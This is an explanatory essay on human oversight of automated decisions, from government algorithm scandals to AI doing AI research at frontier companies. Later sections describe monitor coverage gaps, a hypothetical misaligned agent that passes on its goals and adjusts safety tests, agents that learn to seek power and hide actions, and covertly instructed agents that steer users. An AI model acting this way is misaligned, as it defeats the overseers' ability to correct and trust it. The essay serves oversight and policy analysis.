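Many governments have responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some policies forbid fully automated decisions, but an agency can comply by having someone click "approve". Others stress that officials can overrule the algorithm, but research suggests that people often overrule good advice and accept bad advice, and may bring in biases of their own. A third group requires "meaningful" oversight without establishing that people can provide it. Explanations of an algorithm's advice don't reliably help people notice mistakes, and can make them trust the algorithm more than they should.

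Green also objects that these policies make bad algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm, who then takes the blame for mistakes they had little chance of catching. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would be able to review both.

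Oversight does sometimes work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the county's software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information. A study of one office can't show how common this is, but the finding fits Green's argument that agencies should test oversight rather than assume it works or fails.

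### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the human checking. From 2015, the government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. A computer spread that annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the computer averaged this to A$500 a fortnight for the whole year, so the student would have seemed to be hiding A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. The student then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. Officials had previously followed up about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the scheme could process that many in a week.

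The government learned of the problem early. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal could have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method. It did not concede in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful until November 2019. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

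Being able to take a decision back helps only if someone with that power is willing to use it. The government could have stopped Robodebt at any point, and its older methods still worked. But the scheme was supposed to save a great deal of money, and the people who could end it didn't want to hear that it was wrong.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials received no explanation for high scores. An official who saw only a high score had a reason to look for fraud but no way to judge whether the score was fair.

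The authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Parents who had made small mistakes had to repay entire benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Chin and colleagues treat the scandal as a case of an AI pursuing a goal people did not intend. That explains only part of what happened. The rules were also harsh, some officials were hostile, and the highest administrative court upheld the strict approach until 2019.

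Neither scheme used anything like a superintelligence. A capable, aligned AI would have noticed that students don't earn the same amount all year, and might have refused to send the letters. But in both countries, claimants, lawyers, journalists and politicians outside the agency took years to force a correction. An automated agency would still need outside critics with access to evidence about how it makes decisions.

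### Albania's AI minister

Albania seemed to go much further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister. The EU's security research institute, EUISS (2025), noted that no country had done this before. Diella was to oversee public procurement, and Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

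Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use government services online. Anila Bisha, the actor who lent it her face and voice, has taken the government to court. According to DW, she says that she agreed to a year's use of her image for the chatbot and that nobody told her it would become a minister.

Prosecutors are also investigating the government agency that developed Diella. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) describes the allegation as bid-rigging, which Diella was meant to prevent. Even an AI that can't take bribes can only choose among the bids it receives. If a corrupt official writes a tender with conditions that only one company can meet, an honest evaluator will pick that company.

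Almost a year after the appointment, Rama was still saying that Diella would "eventually" help monitor state purchases, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (undated) gives the economy minister's target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the year after the announcement. In November 2026 Diella introduced a new centralised procurement model in a video message (24 Orë, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). Rama announced that a second AI, Gjoni, would join Diella and handle some procurement processes (*Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”*, 2026).

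None of this suggests that an AI has been deciding who wins Albanian contracts. Diella is called a minister but has not so far had a minister's power, so we can learn little from the case about whether people can take such power back. It does show that a government can greatly exaggerate how much it has delegated to an AI. Citizens could easily underestimate how much has been delegated to a system that ranks every bid but has no face or title.

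### Oversight that loosens in Utah

Utah has delegated a small medical decision to AI, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Since 5 October, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

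This is close to how revocable delegation should work. The state has limited the AI's options and set the stages in advance, and dermatologists could take the work back immediately. The weakness is that 500 patients are too few to detect rare mistakes reliably. If the AI made a serious mistake with one in every 1,000 patients on average, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect record over 500 patients rules out only error rates above about one in 170.

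That may be good enough for acne cream, because the mistakes are mostly mild and patients can stop using it, but it would not be for heart drugs. A state that extended the scheme would need more patients at each stage. It should also tighten the checks again if the weekly samples got worse, since otherwise oversight would only ever loosen.

### Skills that fade

People can also lose the skills they need to take a decision back. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of patients in whom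 doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (of 795 patients) to 22.4% (of 648).

All 19 doctors were experienced, so a drop of six percentage points is worrying. But the study didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully allow for. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 procedures in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so some of the doctors may have been tired. The study gives good reason to suspect that doctors lost some skill, but it can't show that AI caused the whole drop or that the drop would last.

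Randomised trials provide better evidence about causes, though on less important tasks. Chin and colleagues cite three in which people worked on fractions or reading comprehension with an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. In the fractions task, people who lost the assistant gave up more often and solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who never had one. This shows that help can make people worse at carrying on alone, but losing an assistant unexpectedly may also discourage them, and the effect could wear off with practice.

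Losing a skill matters when people may have to do the job themselves again, or judge whether the AI is doing it well. Otherwise, the loss may do no harm. As Chin and colleagues point out, few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, and matches have made everyone better at lighting fires. A reader commenting on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* compares competence to a stock that people use up without noticing, because reviewers can go on sounding competent long after they can no longer do equivalent work. Efforts to maintain human skill also look more wasteful as the AI performs better.

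Regular practice without automation is the obvious way for people to keep their skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that autopilots were weakening their skills. Endoscopists could work without AI one morning a week. Some patients might then get a slightly worse examination to keep the doctors in practice, and it isn't clear that those patients should agree to this.

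### Cognitive surrender

People who still have the necessary skill might not use it. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. A standard example is a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly.

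In the first experiment, people were 25 percentage points more accurate with AI than without it when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying for correct answers and giving immediate feedback changed people's accuracy but did not eliminate the pattern. Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that people adopt an AI's mistakes on short puzzles. Judges and engineers have more training and more to lose, so they may be more careful, but a heavy workload may make them less so.

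Following an AI that is usually right can also be sensible. If the AI answers correctly nine times out of ten and a person only five, the person will do better by always deferring. Deferring becomes a problem when the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

*Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study of situational disempowerment, used an AI to classify about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 showed a severe risk that the user would come away with a distorted view of reality, and severe risks to people's values or actions were rarer. Milder risks were much more common. Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others, so training a chatbot to please people could make the problem worse.

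Even at a rate below one in 1,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of severe cases daily. The study benefits from looking at ordinary use rather than a laboratory task, but a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Someone who asks Claude to write a message to their partner may send it unchanged, rewrite it or decide not to send it. The study therefore mostly measures the potential for disempowerment, and only in one company's product.

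Many users feel that AI gives them more power. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and observation at home and at work. Most participants said that AI had made them more capable, for instance by helping them to organise their thoughts or understand their emotions. A parent in Singapore whose son needed autism support felt better able to judge the clinicians' expertise.

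These gains mattered more to people than the AI's mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce one. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult. Participants with unstable lives reported the largest gains, perhaps because they had fewer people to turn to.

The study shows how regular users feel, not whether they have more control over their lives. It left out people who had tried AI and given up, and several of the researchers work for Google, which makes chatbots. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that feeling more agency may not bring real power. Participants reported fewer gains in dealing with institutions than in other parts of life, and many worried about becoming dependent. A parent could well argue better with a clinic while the clinic hands more of its decisions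 to software the parent will never see.

### AI that helps people reach agreement

AI can also help people make decisions themselves. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafts several statements that the group might endorse, predicts how each member would rank them and shows the group the most promising ones. Members rank these and criticise the winner, which the AI then revises.

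The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The AI's statements also took account of minority opinions rather than just repeating the majority's. The main results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to represent the population.

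A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The groups also had nothing to gain or lose from a compromise. Still, the arrangement works well as revocable delegation, because people could read everything the AI wrote, reject it, and ask a person to mediate instead.

Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) and found that they were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help to run it. An assembly that relied on AI might therefore lose the people who distrust AI most, and its statements would then leave out their views even if the AI treated every participant fairly.

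A mediator that writes the options could also steer the group. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 76,977 people and found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those models were used to persuade, whereas the Habermas Machine was used to find agreement, so the result isn't direct evidence against it. But participants can't tell from a pleasant, balanced paragraph which purpose the AI was given. A public body that used such a mediator would need to publish the mediator's instructions and let outsiders test whether it favoured one side.

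### AI research that AI carries out

The delegation that matters most for superintelligence is happening inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) described AI as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies. By August 2026, AI was leading 26% of Anthropic's work on AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task after a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve.

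*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), uses "handoff" for the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents. This is narrower than a handover, which would transfer final authority over society. The report divides handoff into doing the research, reviewing it, and deciding what to study and what to release.

AI companies have delegated most of the work to AI. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday. Companies are starting to delegate review too. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read about one in every one to two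 million of all transcripts.

Oversight may still work when people review such a small share. If the automated filters pick the right 50, people see the worst cases, as does the official whose second AI selects the doubtful files. But Anthropic said it had not extensively tested the later steps, in which AI summarises the transcripts and people review them. OpenAI has also left reliability standards for its human reviewers to future work. Without such tests, outsiders can't tell whether the filters show reviewers the worst cases or hide them.

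People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, and Anthropic reports that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of AI research the company has measured. But people can formally approve decisions that they have in effect delegated to AI. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a situation where the AIs "call the shots and the humans nod along", even though nobody would overrule a person who objected. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway.

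Pistillo and colleagues fear a "misalignment cycle", which could begin if a secretly misaligned AI agent helped to train its successor and also ran the safety tests. The agent could pass on its goals and adjust the tests so that nobody noticed. The successor would be more capable and could do the same, while people understood less and less of the research.

The speed of AI makes it harder for people to stay in charge. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before anyone ended the run, even though there was only one problem to deal with. If 5,000 flags arrived at once and people went on reading 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. A company would presumably bring in more reviewers during an emergency, but it would also be tempted to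 let AI do the reviewing.

### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano, who warned in 2019 that people might lose control gradually, now thinks they could lose it very soon. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the yearly risk to rise.

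Christiano thinks full automation of AI research could be several months or several years away. He thinks an intelligence explosion like the one I. J. Good described in 1965 could then bring more progress in algorithms in six months than in the previous decade, and would result in superintelligence. Companies train AI agents to maximise reward, which might teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. If people built a superintelligence without better alignment methods, Christiano expects that they would permanently lose control of it and that most people could die.

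Christiano says the percentages express his beliefs and don't come from a model. Nobody can check them against past cases, and automated research might run into limits, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. But he has worked on alignment for many years and has joined OpenAI's board, so he has something to lose by exaggerating. He also says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

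### Why taking research back is expensive

A company can legally take its research back from AI at any time, but doing so slows the work by a larger factor as AI improves. Suppose a project needs 20 hours of AI work and 80 hours of waiting for people. Removing the people would make it five times faster. If a better model does its part in two hours, the project takes 82 hours with people and two without, so removing them makes it 41 times faster even though they cause the same 80-hour delay as before. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has found that waiting for someone to respond already takes up around 80% of the time in sessions with Claude.

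A company that restored human review on its own would slow down while its rivals did not. If an early lead in automated research compounds, as Anthropic expects, the company might never catch up. Everyone, including the rivals, would share the safety benefit, so each company has a reason to hope that another will slow down first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar pressure on whole societies, but there are only a few leading AI companies, which should make an agreement easier.

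Some people hope that the AI itself would return control. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might hand decisions back if they concluded that taking them over had been a mistake by human standards. An aligned AI might well do this, but people would be relying on its alignment just when they had reason to doubt it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes a more limited delegation, in which AIs deal with the risks from powerful AI while people keep their options open and control the long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. For that to work, people would need a way to check that the AIs had not settled those questions while dealing with the risks.

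### What disclosure and staged limits could change

Companies currently choose what to reveal about delegating decisions to AI and how to measure it. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a common standard. Companies would report which decisions they reserve for people, how much computing power AI agents can use without permission, and how long people take to deal with a problem after a monitor flags it. Anthropic has said it may require human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

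The most useful proposal is to plant mistakes and count how many are caught. US airport security already does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. An AI company could hide 100 flaws, such as a secret way into a program, in its agents' work. If the monitors caught 90 and people caught five of the rest, five would get through. The company could also slip bad proposals into the decisions that people are supposed to make, and count how many they reject. These tests would provide the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight.

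Such tests have limits. Reviewers may try harder if they suspect a test, and the tests would include only flaws that people had thought of, whereas a very capable AI might find others. Apollo Research also tests AI companies' monitors, so it could benefit from a rule requiring outside testing. That is a reason to let other organisations do some of the testing, but not to leave companies to test themselves.

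If disclosure were the only requirement, a company could report that its reviewers miss half the planted flaws and carry on. Staged limits would make what agents may do depend on the reviewers' results. For example, agents might be allowed to run small experiments alone only while reviewers catch at least 95% of planted flaws. Utah's published stages depend on the number of patients, but these limits would depend on whether the oversight was working, and they could tighten as well as loosen.

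If every leading company followed the same limits and outsiders could verify it, a company could restore human review without falling behind. Christiano thinks developers can do a good deal alone, including slowing down, sharing evidence about risk and working towards common standards. But he thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level will take coordination within and between countries. A limit on American companies alone would still leave them worried about Chinese competitors, and vice versa.
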